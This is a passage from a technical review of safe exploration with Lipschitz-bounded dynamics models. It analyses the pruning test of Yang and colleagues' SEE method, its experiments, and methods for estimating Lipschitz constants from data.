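Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of removable transition. A transition $(x,u,x')$ is removable of the first kind if the agent has tried $(x,u)$ and it led somewhere other than $x'$. After exploring a zone, the agent can reduce the outcome set of each pair $(x,u)$ in it to a single state. A candidate model is a function that assigns each pair one next state from its outcome set and is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$. A transition is removable of the second kind if no candidate model contains it.

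Checking every candidate is out of the question, so they turn the problem into one about a graph. Each vertex is a transition that the uncertain model still allows. An edge joins two vertices if they belong to different state-action pairs and

$$d(x_1', x_2') \;\le\; L\, d\big((x_1,u_1),(x_2,u_2)\big),$$

so that one Lipschitz function could contain both. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. If there are $N$ state-action pairs, a clique of $N$ vertices must contain exactly one transition for each pair, because no edge joins two transitions of the same pair. It therefore specifies a next state for every pair, and its edges show that the resulting function is Lipschitz with constant $L$. Conversely, the transitions of any candidate model form such a clique. A transition is thus consistent with the data and the assumptions if and only if it belongs to an $N$-clique.

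This is exact, but the graphs are large. The double integrator in the experiments has 41 positions, 31 velocities and 5 actions, which makes 6,355 state-action pairs and about 80,000 vertices at the start.

### A test that runs in polynomial time

In practice, SEE uses a test that takes less computation. It prunes a transition if some other pair has no remaining outcome compatible with it, meaning no vertex that shares an edge with it. This is valid because an $N$-clique containing the transition would need a vertex from every pair. Each removal can leave other transitions without a compatible outcome in some pair, so SEE repeats the test until it finds nothing more to prune.

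SEE never prunes a true next state if the prior is well-calibrated and $L \ge L_f$. At the start, every outcome set contains its true next state. Any two true transitions satisfy the Lipschitz inequality with $L_f$, and therefore also with $L$, so an edge joins them. SEE prunes a transition only when some other state-action pair has no compatible outcome left. Until a true transition is pruned, every other pair still has its true next state, which is compatible, so no true transition can be the first to be pruned. By the same argument, SEE keeps all the transitions of any other candidate model that fits the observations.

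Computer scientists call this test arc consistency. It comes from constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing a value for each of many variables under rules that link them, as in a sudoku. Here the variables are the state-action pairs, the values are their possible next states, and the rules are the Lipschitz inequalities. Arc consistency deletes a value if some other variable has no remaining value compatible with it, as a sudoku player does when crossing out the digits that a row already contains.

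Once the agent has tried a pair, only one outcome remains for it, so comparing other pairs with it gives the ball-intersection rule of Bıyık and colleagues. SEE can also prune outcomes by comparing untried pairs with each other, using the outcomes the prior allows for each.

In the double integrator, for example, the prior gives the exact next state for 39 state-action pairs near the origin. For any other pair, it allows all grid states within 2 of the true next state, usually 13 of them. The pair with position 2, velocity $-1$ and action 1 is not among the 39. Its true next state is $(1,0)$, and the prior allows 13 states centered there. Two pairs whose next states the prior gives exactly are one unit away. The same action leads from $(2,0)$ to $(2,1)$, and from $(1,-1)$ to $(0,0)$. With $L = \sqrt 3$, the next state must be within 1.73 of both $(2,1)$ and $(0,0)$, which leaves only $(1,0)$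 and $(1,1)$ on the grid. The agent already knows how to stay safe from both, so the pair enters the feasible zone before anyone has tried it.

The test takes time of order $N^3M^3$ in the worst case, where $M$ is the size of the largest outcome set. One sweep compares every transition with every other, which takes $N^2M^2$ operations, and there can be as many as $NM$ sweeps if each prunes a single transition. Standard arc-consistency algorithms recheck only the transitions that the latest removal might affect. Using one would give the same result and reduce the worst case to order $N^2M^3$.

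### When checking two transitions at a time is enough

The test can err only by being too cautious, since it may keep a next state that no candidate model allows. Without a prior, this error usually cannot happen because of theorems about extending Lipschitz functions that *Kirszbraun's Intersection Property and Nonexpansive Extensions* (2026) traces to McShane, Whitney and Kirszbraun in the 1930s.

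Suppose that next states are single numbers and that the agent has seen each pair $z_i$ lead to $x_i'$. At any other pair $z$, the Lipschitz condition gives

$$\max_i \big( x_i' - L\, d(z, z_i) \big) \;\le\; f(z) \;\le\; \min_i \big( x_i' + L\, d(z, z_i) \big).$$

*Asymptotic and nonlinear geometries of Banach spaces and their interactions* (2025) gives a short proof that the right-hand side, as a function of $z$, is Lipschitz with constant $L$ and agrees with the data. The same is true of the left-hand side by symmetry, and *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* (2026) notes that every other extension lies between them. A weighted average of the two is Lipschitz with the same constant, so every number between them is the value of some candidate model at $z$, and none can be pruned.

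When there are several state variables, *Weak limits of quasiminimizing sequences* (2020) explains that extending each coordinate separately can raise the Lipschitz constant by a factor that depends on the number of coordinates, whereas Kirszbraun's theorem gives an extension with the original constant if all distances are Euclidean. The extension can also stay inside any convex region that contains the observed next states, including a box-shaped state space.

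Bıyık and colleagues measure the distance between state-action pairs as $L_x\, d(x_1,x_2) + L_u\, d(u_1,u_2)$. This is not a straight-line distance, so any two observed transitions can be compatible even when no candidate model fits them all. If both constants are 1, the pairs with state $(-1,0)$ and action 0, state $(1,0)$ and action 0, and state $(0,0)$ and action 1 are each 2 away from the other two. Their next states could therefore form a triangle with sides of length 2. The pair with state $(0,0)$ and action 0 is 1 away from all three, so its next state would have to be within 1 of each corner. But even the centre of the triangle is about 1.15 from the corners, so no candidate model exists. This problem does not arise in their simulations, where the states are single numbers, because the McShane formula then works with any distance.

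A prior model spoils exactness for a different reason. The extension theorems let the function take any value it needs at the other pairs, whereas a prior restricts those values. Suppose there are only three pairs, A, B and C, with A two units from each of the others and B one unit from C. Let $L = 1$, and let the prior allow these next states:

| Pair | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| A | $-1,\ 0,\ 1$ |
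| B | $-2,\ 3$ |
| C | $-3,\ 2$ |

The two candidate models give $(-1,-2,-3)$ and $(1,3,2)$ for A, B and C. Neither gives 0 at A, but SEE's test keeps that value because it is compatible with $-2$ at B and with 2 at C. Those two values can't occur together, because they are 4 apart and the values at B and C can differ by at most 1.

Checking larger groups of pairs would help but would not always settle the matter. *Sharp finiteness principles for Lipschitz selections* (2017) considers the case in which each point has its own convex set of allowed values. It proves that if every group of points up to a certain size has a Lipschitz function through its sets, then so does the whole collection, but possibly with a larger constant. SEE's outcome sets are scattered grid points, which are not convex, so the theorem does not cover them.

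### Is exact pruning really intractable?

Yang and colleagues argue that exact pruning is NP-hard. A program that could decide whether each transition belongs to an $N$-clique could also decide whether the graph contains an $N$-clique, which is an NP-complete problem.

This doesn't quite prove that the problem is hard. The clique problem is hard for arbitrary graphs, but the edges here come from distances, which might make it easier. The paper notes that the vertices also fall into $N$ groups with no edges inside a group, but says only that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for such graphs. More awkwardly, if the prior is well-calibrated and $L \ge L_f$, the true dynamics form an $N$-clique, so the answer to whether one exists is always yes.

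In one dimension, exact pruning is easy. If SEE's test stops with every outcome set nonempty, the largest numbers left in each set form a candidate model. They are all compatible because the largest number at one pair has a compatible partner at any other pair, so the largest number at the other pair can't be too far below it, and the same holds in reverse. To check whether a transition belongs to some candidate, we reduce its pair's outcome set to that one next state and run the test again. The transition is removable if and only if some outcome set ends up empty. In the example above, fixing 0 at A removes 3 from B and $-3$ from C. This leaves $-2$ and 2 without partners, so both sets become empty.

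The conclusion of Yang and colleagues does hold with two state variables, at least if actions can have many dimensions. The proof uses an NP-complete colouring problem. A network has two groups of nodes, with links only between the groups, and each node must be given one of three colours so that linked nodes differ, when some nodes may use only some of the colours. Each node becomes an action, and its permitted colours become the possible next states, placed at corners of a hexagon of radius $r$. Nodes in one group have their colours at alternate corners, and nodes in the other have each colour at the opposite corner. Across the groups, equal colours are then $2r$ apart and different colours are $r$ apart. With enough action dimensions, the actions can be chosen so that the Lipschitz bound is just under $2r$ for linked nodes and exactly $2r$ for all other pairs. The bound then forbids only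 equal colours on linked nodes, so a candidate model exists exactly when a colouring does.

The construction adds the same faraway state to every outcome set, so there is always at least one candidate, in which everything leads to that state. It then adds one more action, whose possible outcomes are the centre of the hexagon and the faraway state. The centre can be removed exactly when the colouring is impossible. This construction needs about as many action dimensions as there are nodes, so it leaves open whether exact pruning is hard for SEE's test problems, which all have a single action variable.

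### The double integrator and the cost of a large constant

In all three experiments, Yang and colleagues built the prior by drawing a ball around the true next state. The prior is therefore well-calibrated, and its errors are the same size everywhere. They report no constraint violations. Their main measure is recall, the size of the explored zone divided by that of the largest feasible zone under the true dynamics.

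On the double integrator, SEE reached 100% recall even with a loose prior. It took 3 rounds when the prior's balls of possible next states had radius 1, and 11 rounds when they had radius 10, which allows up to 317 next states per state-action pair. Recall depended much more on the size of the region where the prior was exact. It was 0.04% when the prior was exact for only one pair at the origin, 0.44% when it was exact for states within 1 of the origin, and 100% when it was exact for states within 2.

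The choice of $L$ mattered just as much:

| $L$ | Rounds | Recall | Surplus next states per pair outside the true zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% | 5.6 |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% | 8.4 |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% | 12.0 |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% | 12.0 |

The dynamics are simple enough that the largest feasible zone can be counted by hand, and it contains 2,499 pairs. A recall of 0.84% is therefore 21 pairs, which is the zone the agent has before it learns anything. At $L = 2.00$, the agent gained six more pairs and stopped.

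The drop is probably so sudden because the states lie on a whole-number grid. The distance between two next states can only take certain values, so a small change in $L$ often doesn't change which next states the bound allows. The next table shows how many next states the agent must consider for a pair, before it uses the prior, if it knows where one other pair leads. The number depends on the distance between the two pairs.

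| Distance between pairs | $L=1.73$ | $L=1.90$ | $L=1.99$ | $L=2.00$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 9 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| $\sqrt2$ | 21 | 21 | 21 | 25 |
| $\sqrt3$ | 25 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| $2$ | 37 | 45 | 45 | 49 |
| $\sqrt5$ | 45 | 61 | 61 | 69 |
| $\sqrt6$ | 57 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

At these short distances, which account for most of the pruning, $L = 1.90$ and $L = 1.99$ have practically the same effect. At $L = 2.00$, four of the six bounds loosen. The bound for the nearest pairs then allows 13 next states, as many as the prior allowed, so a neighbour's result adds little information. A run at $L = 1.99$ would probably have reached 100% or close to it.

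The loss is so large once it comes because exploration depends on its own earlier results, not because of the grid. If the first few results don't make enough new pairs available, there is no second batch of data. SEE failed at $L = 1.73$ with a smaller exact starting region for the same reason. So the experiment does not show that a 10% overestimate is harmless in general and a 16% one fatal. The drop would come somewhere else on another system, on a finer grid or with a larger starting region, and perhaps in smaller steps.

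### Why 1.73 is slightly too small

The true constant of the double integrator is $\sqrt 3 = 1.73205\ldots$, but Yang and colleagues print $L = 1.73$. The printed value is about a tenth of a percent too small, so it is not a valid upper bound.

Two state-action pairs that differ by 1 in position, 2 in velocity and 1 in action are $\sqrt{1+4+1} = 2.449$ apart. Their next positions differ by $1+2 = 3$ and their next velocities by $2+1 = 3$, so the next states are $\sqrt{18} = 4.243$ apart. With $L = 1.73$, the Lipschitz bound is $1.73 \times 2.449 = 4.238$, so the two true transitions count as incompatible.

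This situation occurs in the default experiment. The prior includes the exact result of doing nothing at the origin, which is to stay there. At position 1 and velocity 2, the true result of action 1 is $(3,3)$. If the program used 1.73 as printed, it would prune $(3,3)$ in its first sweep but keep incorrect neighbouring states. The error would be harmless here because $(3,3)$ is far from any limit. Near the edge of the grid, the same error could remove the only outcome that would have ruled out the action.

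The code may well have used $\sqrt 3$ to full precision. The results show no sign of trouble, since there were no violations and the explored zone was exactly the size of the true one, whereas wrongly admitted pairs would have made it larger. Anyone who copies the number from the paper should still round it up. With $L = 1.74$, the counts for all six distances in the table are the same as with $\sqrt3$, so the extra margin makes no difference at short range.

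### The pendulum and the unicycle

The pendulum is nonlinear, and SEE did much worse on it. The state is an angle and an angular velocity on a 21 by 21 grid, with seven possible torques. At the default settings, the zone stopped growing after 14 rounds with a recall of 52.05%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium itself may be smaller than the true zone, or that the polynomial-time test may have left next states that exact pruning would have removed. They did not separate these two explanations.

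Here SEE was sensitive to nearly every parameter. Enlarging the prior's balls from 3 to 4 grid steps cut recall to 10.10%. Raising $L$ from 3 to 4 cut it to 8.55%, and the zone never grew. SEE also used separate constants for the state and the action in this experiment. Raising the action constant $L_u$ from 2 to 3 cut recall to 9.88%. Raising the state constant $L_x$ from 3 to 4 changed nothing because $L_x$ was already redundant. For two pairs with the same action, the overall constant of 3 imposes the same bound as $L_x = 3$.

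It is doubtful whether any of these constants were valid. In the printed equation, the next angular velocity is

$$\dot\theta + 0.3\,(-14.7 \sin\theta + 3u).$$

Near $\theta = 0$, the next velocity changes by 4.41 per radian of angle, by 1 per unit of current velocity and by 0.9 per unit of torque, so the true Lipschitz constant is at least $\sqrt{4.41^2 + 1^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 4.6$. Measured in grid steps, it is about 4.7. Yang and colleagues tried only 3 and 4, which are both too low. Rounding each result to the nearest grid state can raise the constant further, because two nearby next states may fall in different cells. The code may scale the torque in a way the text doesn't mention. If it doesn't, the safety proof covers none of the pendulum runs, and a valid constant would probably have kept the agent near its starting zone.

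The unicycle was the largest problem. It has two position variables and a heading, moves at a constant 1 metre per second, and must avoid a rectangular obstacle. The grid has 35,805 state-action pairs before accounting for the obstacle. The prior had no exact region this time, but SEE still reached a recall of 95.78% in 10 rounds. SEE didn't need an exact region because the states at the right-hand edge lie beyond the obstacle and face away from it, so they were already safe under the prior. The zone then grew from right to left. All headings on the grid are within 45° of straight right, so the unicycle leaves the map within about 11 steps whatever it does, and leaving evidently counts as safe. That makes the task easier than one where the agent must stay within limits or find its way back.

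### What SEE requires of the agent

Yang and colleagues assume that each experiment can begin in any state, although nobody may stop it early to prevent a violation. The unicycle example depends on this free choice of starting state. Its zone grows to the left, but the unicycle only travels to the right, so it can never drive to the pairs it needs to try next. Choosing the starting state is easy in a simulator, but somebody would have to launch a real machine at a chosen position, speed and heading again and again. The method of Bıyık and colleagues avoids this by following known transitions from one experiment to the next.

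SEE also requires the agent to try every pair in the zone, up to 2,499 of them for the double integrator. Many of these are deep inside the zone and teach the agent little about what lies outside it. The proof that the test never prunes a true transition doesn't depend on complete exploration, so an agent could try the most informative pairs first and skip the rest. But it couldn't then claim to have reached the equilibrium.

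The first zone must also not be empty. If the prior is so rough that every pair has a dangerous outcome, the agent has no safe action to take and learns nothing. Both of SEE's algorithms go through all states and actions one by one, so SEE is no better suited to systems with many variables than the method of Bıyık and colleagues. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the zone and the outcome sets with neural networks, but this would lose the deterministic guarantee unless someone could bound the networks' errors.

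Even if the prior turns out not to be well-calibrated, the agent stays safe as long as the worst next state in the outcome set is at least as dangerous as the true one. Yang and colleagues write this condition as

$$\max_{x' \in F(x,u)} \min_{u'} G(x',u') \;\ge\; \min_{u'} G\big(f(x,u),u'\big).$$

(Their text calls the left-hand side "lower", but the formula is right because larger values of $G$ mean more danger.) The left-hand side is 0 for a pair in the zone, so the right-hand side must also be 0, which means the true next state has a safe action in the zone too. The condition therefore needs to hold only for pairs in the zone, although they state it for all pairs.

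The agent can't check this condition, but it can detect one kind of failure. With a well-calibrated prior and a large enough $L$, no outcome set can become empty, so an empty set proves that the prior is miscalibrated or $L$ is too small. A program has to check for empty sets explicitly, because an empty set contains no unsafe state and a simple check for unsafe outcomes would allow the action.

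## Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

Both methods so far need a number $L$ at least as large as the true constant $L_f$, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has no equations from which to derive one. Its data alone can show that a value of $L$ is too small, but not that it is large enough.

### The steepest slope in the data

Call a state-action pair a point, written $z$, so that each transition records the next state $f(z)$ for one point. The obvious estimate of the constant is the steepest slope between any two recorded points,

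$$\hat L = \max_{i \ne j} \frac{d\big(f(z_i), f(z_j)\big)}{d(z_i, z_j)}.$$

None of these ratios can exceed $L_f$, so $\hat L$ is a lower bound on it. The estimate rises towards $L_f$ as samples fill the space, but the data do not show how far below $L_f$ it still is.

Suppose the dynamics have a small slope except in a steep region that fills 1% of the domain. A uniform sample misses this region with probability 0.99, so 100 samples all miss it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. It takes 299 samples to bring this probability below 5%, and a designer who doesn't know the region's size can't work out how many to take.

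A cleverer estimator would not solve the problem. Suppose a rule turns any 100 samples into a finite number. For a flat function, there is some number $m$ that the rule's answers exceed in at most 1% of trials. If we add a bump with slope $2m$ that fills a millionth of the domain, all the samples miss it more than 99.99% of the time, and the rule gives the same answer as before. So in nearly 99% of trials it returns at most half the true constant. Knowing the range of $f$ doesn't help either, because a bump this narrow can have slope $2m$ and still be very low.

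*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) also concludes that nobody can estimate an upper bound for the Lipschitz constant without sampling every point, because the constant is a supremum over the whole space. The paper instead constructs a lower confidence bound, which lies below the true constant with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and suggests that with a large $\alpha$ it can serve "in some sense" as an upper bound. But a large $\alpha$ only allows the estimate to exceed the true constant more often, without guaranteeing that it will.

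An upper bound therefore requires an assumption about what happens between the samples. In one dimension, suppose the slope of $f$ changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance. Between two neighbouring samples, the slope must equal the observed one at some point, so if they are $w$ apart it can't exceed the observed slope by more than $Cw$ anywhere in between. If the samples span the domain and the widest gap is $w$, then

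$$L_f \le \hat L + Cw.$$

This is a valid upper bound from finitely many samples, but it requires a value for $C$, and the samples provide as little information about $C$ as they did about $L_f$.

### Deriving a bound from physics

If the equations are known and $f$ is differentiable, the constant on a convex region is the largest norm of the matrix of partial derivatives there. For a linear system this matrix is the same everywhere, so Yang and colleagues could calculate the constant of the double integrator exactly. They say that this is not possible for most practical control problems, and that designers usually choose a large value instead.

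A designer who knows the form of the equations but not every parameter can take the worst case over the plausible range. In the pendulum experiment of Yang and colleagues, the next angular velocity is

$$\dot\theta + \Delta t \left( -\frac{3g}{2l}\sin\theta + \frac{3}{ml^2}\,u \right).$$

The earlier slope of 4.6 was for a length $l$ of 1 metre, a mass $m$ of 1 kilogram and a time step $\Delta t$ of 0.3 seconds. If the length and the mass could each be up to 20% off, the worst case is the shortest and lightest pendulum, because it reacts most strongly to gravity and torque. Its partial derivatives are 5.51 for the angle, 1 for the velocity and 1.76 for the torque, so the slope can reach $\sqrt{5.51^2 + 1^2 + 1.76^2} \approx 5.9$.

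Such a bound gives a deterministic guarantee, provided the equations have the right form and the ranges contain the true values. In practice, the first condition is more likely to fail. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) lists friction, slip and flexing among the effects that make modelling assumptions break down on real machines.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) also suggests getting the constant from high-fidelity simulation, where a simulated robot can visit places that would destroy a real one. But slopes measured in a simulator again give only a lower bound on the simulator's own constant, and the real machine may have steeper dynamics.

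Some algorithms directly compute an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a function that is fully known but complicated, such as a trained neural network. Knuth and colleagues considered one for their learned models, but it could not handle networks as large as theirs. They note that the faster alternatives give looser bounds.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

In 1973, while working on algorithms that search for the highest point of an unknown function, Strongin multiplied the steepest observed slope, $\hat L$, by a factor $r > 1$. If the samples eventually fill the domain, $\hat L$ approaches $L_f$, so $r\hat L$ must eventually exceed $L_f$, but we can't tell from the data when it has.

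The factor is large enough if $r \ge L_f / \hat L$, and this ratio has no upper limit. If all the samples come from a flat part of the function, $\hat L$ is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, call overestimates of this kind "provably unreliable", even for functions that are Lipschitz everywhere. One of their test functions was designed to make such a factor fail.

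### Fitting a distribution to the steepest slopes

Wood and Zhang (1996) try to infer the gap between $\hat L$ and $L_f$ from how often nearly-steepest slopes occur. Yang and colleagues recommend their method to designers who have a set of transitions recorded in advance. With the two checks that Knuth and colleagues add, it works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ independent couples of points from the region where the constant has to hold, calculate the slope for each couple, and keep only the largest.
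2. Repeat this to get many batch maxima $s_1, \dots, s_m$.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them. This distribution gives a maximum the probability
$$P(S \le s) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\gamma - s}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$
of being at most $s$, for $s < \gamma$. The location parameter $\gamma$ is the upper limit that no slope exceeds, so its fitted value $\hat\gamma$ estimates $L_f$.
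4. Compare the fitted curve with the observed maxima using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which rejects the fit if the two distributions are too far apart at any value. Knuth and colleagues use a significance level of 0.05 and report failure if the test rejects.
5. Add a margin, and use $\hat\gamma + \Phi^{-1}(\rho)\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is the standard error of $\hat\gamma$, $\rho$ is the desired probability of an overestimate and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For $\rho = 0.975$ the margin is 1.96 standard errors.

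The method relies on a theorem by Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko. If the maximum of many independent draws converges to a distribution after rescaling, that distribution must be one of three types. The reverse Weibull is the type with a finite upper limit.

The function $f(z) = z^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1 illustrates the theorem. The slope between two points $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $z_1 + z_2$, so the true constant is 2, though the slopes of random pairs fall below it. For small $t$, a slope exceeds $2 - t$ with probability $t^2/2$. All the slopes in a batch of 100 therefore stay below $2-t$ with probability $(1 - t^2/2)^{100} \approx e^{-50t^2}$, so the largest slope in a batch approximately follows a reverse Weibull distribution with $\gamma = 2$, $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.14$. These batch maxima average about 1.87. The fit recovers the missing 0.13 from how quickly the maxima become rarer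 near the top of their range.

Knuth and colleagues say that the result exceeds the true constant with probability $\rho$, but only in the limit of infinitely large batches. This guarantee also requires deterministic dynamics, because two noisy measurements at the same point would give an infinite slope. The samples must also be drawn independently from the whole region in question.

The theorem gives no minimum batch size, and a narrow steep stretch can make any fixed size too small. Suppose $z^2$ had an extra bump that filled 0.1% of the interval. A couple shows the bump's full slope only if both of its points land inside, which happens less than once in a million draws. With 100 batches of 100 couples, the chance of seeing the full slope is at most 1%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is little help because it checks only the maxima that occurred, and these may fit a limit of 2 very well. The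 usual thresholds also make the test too lenient, because they are meant for a curve that was not fitted to the same data.

Yet those 10,000 pairs contain 20,000 points, of which about 20 lie in the bump. Comparing every point with every other would reveal the bump's slope. The method leaves out most of these comparisons because its theory requires independent draws. A designer who uses it should therefore also calculate $\hat L$ over all the points, since no valid Lipschitz constant can be smaller than that value.

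Other guarantees also depend on an estimated Lipschitz constant. Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, build a simplified model of an unknown system from samples and use it to design a controller. Their model is correct on the whole state space with confidence $1 - \beta$. They contrast this with an earlier method, whose model may always be wrong on a small part of the space. To extend the guarantee from the samples to the whole space, they tighten each constraint by a margin proportional to a Lipschitz constant, which they estimate with extreme value theory. If the estimate is too low, the margin is too small, and their theorem no longer supports the stated confidence.

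### Smoothing the observed slopes

Chakrabarty and colleagues use all the couples. They want a controller that is safe from the start for a system with an unknown nonlinear part, and they need the Lipschitz constant of that part. From $N$ recorded points they calculate every slope $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ and estimate the density of slopes by replacing each one with a small smooth bump of width $h$:

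$$\hat p(\ell) = \frac{1}{nh} \sum_{r=1}^{n} \kappa\left(\frac{\ell - \ell_r}{h}\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the shape of each bump. The estimated constant is the largest $\ell$ at which $\hat p(\ell)$ is at least a small threshold $\beta$. Each bump extends beyond the slope that produced it, so the estimate can exceed the steepest slope in the data. Lowering $\beta$ makes the estimate larger.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this on five functions of one variable, with 100 runs for each setting. The table gives the average estimates for $\beta = 0.01$.

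| Function | True constant | 100 points | 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\cos \pi x$ | 3.141 | 3.361 | 3.252 |
| $x - x^3/3$ | 1.000 | 1.018 | 1.005 |
| $\sin x + \sin(2x/3)$ | 1.667 | 1.780 | 1.684 |
| Function built to defeat safety factors | 8.378 | 8.969 | 8.507 |
| $\max\{1 - 3\sin x,\ e^{-\sin x}\}$ | 3.0 | 3.139 | 3.043 |

They report that every run gave an overestimate, although some of the margins were small. For $x - x^3/3$ with 500 points, the estimates averaged 1.005 with a standard deviation of 0.004.

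Their theorem proves something weaker. It assumes that the function is twice continuously differentiable, that the samples are uniform and that the data surround a point where the slope is steepest. Then, with $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, some couple has a slope of at least $(1-\delta)L_f - C_0\delta$ with probability at least

$$1 - 3\exp\left(-n\,c\,\delta^{2d-1}\right),$$

where $C_0$ and $c$ are constants that depend on the problem. So the steepest observed slope comes close to the true constant from below. Nothing in the theorem says that smoothing lifts the estimate above it. The amount of lift depends on $h$ and $\beta$, and neither carries any information about a stretch that the samples missed.

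### Allowing for noisy measurements

Noise can create the opposite problem by making a gentle function look steep. If two inputs measure 0.1 apart and their outputs 0.3 apart, the apparent slope is 3. But if each of the four measurements could be off by 0.05, the outputs may differ by only 0.2 and the inputs by as much as 0.2, so we can be sure only that the slope reaches 1.

Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, build this correction into the estimate. They want to decide whether a newly observed trajectory could have come from a system that they know only through noisy data. For output errors of at most $\varepsilon_v$ and input errors of at most $\varepsilon_s$, they use

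$$\hat L = \max\left\{0,\ \max_{j \ne k} \frac{|\tilde y_j - \tilde y_k| - 2\varepsilon_v}{\|\tilde s_j - \tilde s_k\| + 2\varepsilon_s}\right\},$$

where $\tilde s$ and $\tilde y$ are the measured inputs and outputs. By the triangle inequality, this can't exceed the true constant if measurement error is the only noise. Their system also has process noise, meaning small random disturbances of the dynamics themselves, of size up to $\varepsilon_w$. The formula would have to subtract $2\varepsilon_w$ from the numerator as well to remain a lower bound. Leaving it out can only raise the estimate, which is the safer direction, but not by a reliable amount.

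They also claim that, given enough data, the estimate is close to the true constant with high probability. They cite a result from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires $N \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ independent samples. It guarantees, with probability above $1-\delta$, that less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of all couples violate the estimated bound. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 300 samples are enough. But this limits only how common violations are, not their size, so the violating couples could have slopes a thousand times $\hat L$. Couples taken from the same trajectories also aren't independent, as the result requires them to be.

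A small share of violations is a poor guarantee for an agent that may take thousands of actions. An algorithm that seeks informative actions near the edge of the safe set may also encounter the violating pairs far more often than uniform sampling would.

### How many samples an accurate estimate needs

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, prove lower bounds on how much data any estimator of the Lipschitz constant needs, with and without noise. They also propose LCLS, an estimator based on least-squares regression that converges to the true constant as the amount of data grows. It works under various noise assumptions with little prior knowledge of the function or the noise, and it runs faster than earlier estimators that provably converge.

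A rough calculation shows why the number of samples grows so quickly. Suppose again that the slope changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance. The slope can then rise by $\epsilon$ and fall back within a patch about $\epsilon/C$ wide. To be sure of detecting that rise, an estimator needs a sample in every patch of that size, and in $d$ dimensions there are on the order of $(C/\epsilon)^d$ such patches.

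Noise greatly increases the number of samples needed. The extra slope changes the value of $f$ within its patch by only about $\epsilon^2/C$. Detecting this change against noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ requires on the order of $(\sigma C/\epsilon^2)^2$ samples in each patch. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total number of samples therefore grows like $\epsilon^{-(d+4)}$, compared with $\epsilon^{-d}$ without noise.

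For the pendulum, which has three dimensions (angle, velocity and torque), halving the error takes 8 times as many samples without noise and 128 times as many with noise. For a quadrotor with ten state variables and four rotor speeds, the factors are about 16,000 and 260,000. The bound of Chakrabarty and colleagues has the exponent $2d-1$, which gives a factor of 32 for the pendulum even without noise. Their bound grows faster because they look for a single pair of points with almost the maximum slope between them, and such a pair has to line up almost exactly with the steepest direction.

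An estimate accurate to within $\epsilon$ can still be too low by up to $\epsilon$. The designer can correct for this by adding $\epsilon$ to the estimate, but only if they know $C$, because the number of samples needed to guarantee that accuracy depends on $C$.

### Slopes inside the safe set, a constant outside it

All these statistical methods assume that the samples come from the region where the constant has to hold. Knuth and colleagues need independent samples from the region in which their robot will move. Chakrabarty and colleagues assume that the function is at its steepest somewhere within the region surrounded by the data. They give the example of $1.5\sin q$, which is steepest at $q = 0$, so data on both sides of zero satisfy the assumption.

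In safe exploration, the agent can measure slopes only inside the safe set, but it needs the Lipschitz constant to judge actions outside it. Collecting more data inside the set doesn't solve this. In Muddy Jumper, a million transitions on firm ground would all give a slope of 1 for a fixed jump and never show the mud's slope of 3. Every batch maximum would also be 1, so the Weibull method would have no variation to fit, and the smoothed density would extend only slightly above 1. A safety factor would have to be at least 3 to cover the mud, but the agent couldn't learn that from firm-ground data.

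Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the Lipschitz constant from data that exist before exploration starts. This works if the data include dangerous states, for example from an older machine that crashed, but most records come from careful operation. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an earlier project in which a human expert supervised the first experiments to keep them safe. Data from such experiments also come from a safe region, though a larger one.

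The agent could instead raise $L$ whenever it observes a steeper slope. But the safety proofs require certified states to stay certified, and raising $L$ breaks that guarantee. The agent has to recheck every certificate that used the old constant, and it may find that it no longer has a guaranteed way back from its current state.

A more principled solution is to assume that the slope changes by at most $C$ per unit distance. To judge a pair at distance $r$ from the points it has tried, the agent only needs a constant that is valid between those points and the new pair. If the slope at the nearest tried point is at most $L_{\text{in}}$, it is at most $L_{\text{in}} + Cr$ on the way to the new pair. The agent can measure the slope near the edge of the region it has tried, take a short step outwards and measure again. It has to estimate the local slope from nearby transitions, which requires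 a further margin. This method fails where conditions change abruptly. At the edge of the mud, the slope for a full jump back towards the centre changes instantly from 1 to 3, so no finite $C$ is valid.

### Lowering the constant until exploration works

If the true constant is unknown, Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate and lowering it gradually until the agent finds a reasonable solution. They add that the value must not fall below the true constant, but nothing in the procedure shows when it is about to.

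In Muddy Jumper, if the robot expands its safe set from the same two known jumps as before, but with any $L_x$ above 1, the set's edge approaches $3L_x/(L_x - 1)$.

| $L_x$ | Edge of the safe set |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 3 (true constant) | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 9 |
| 1.4 | 10.5 |

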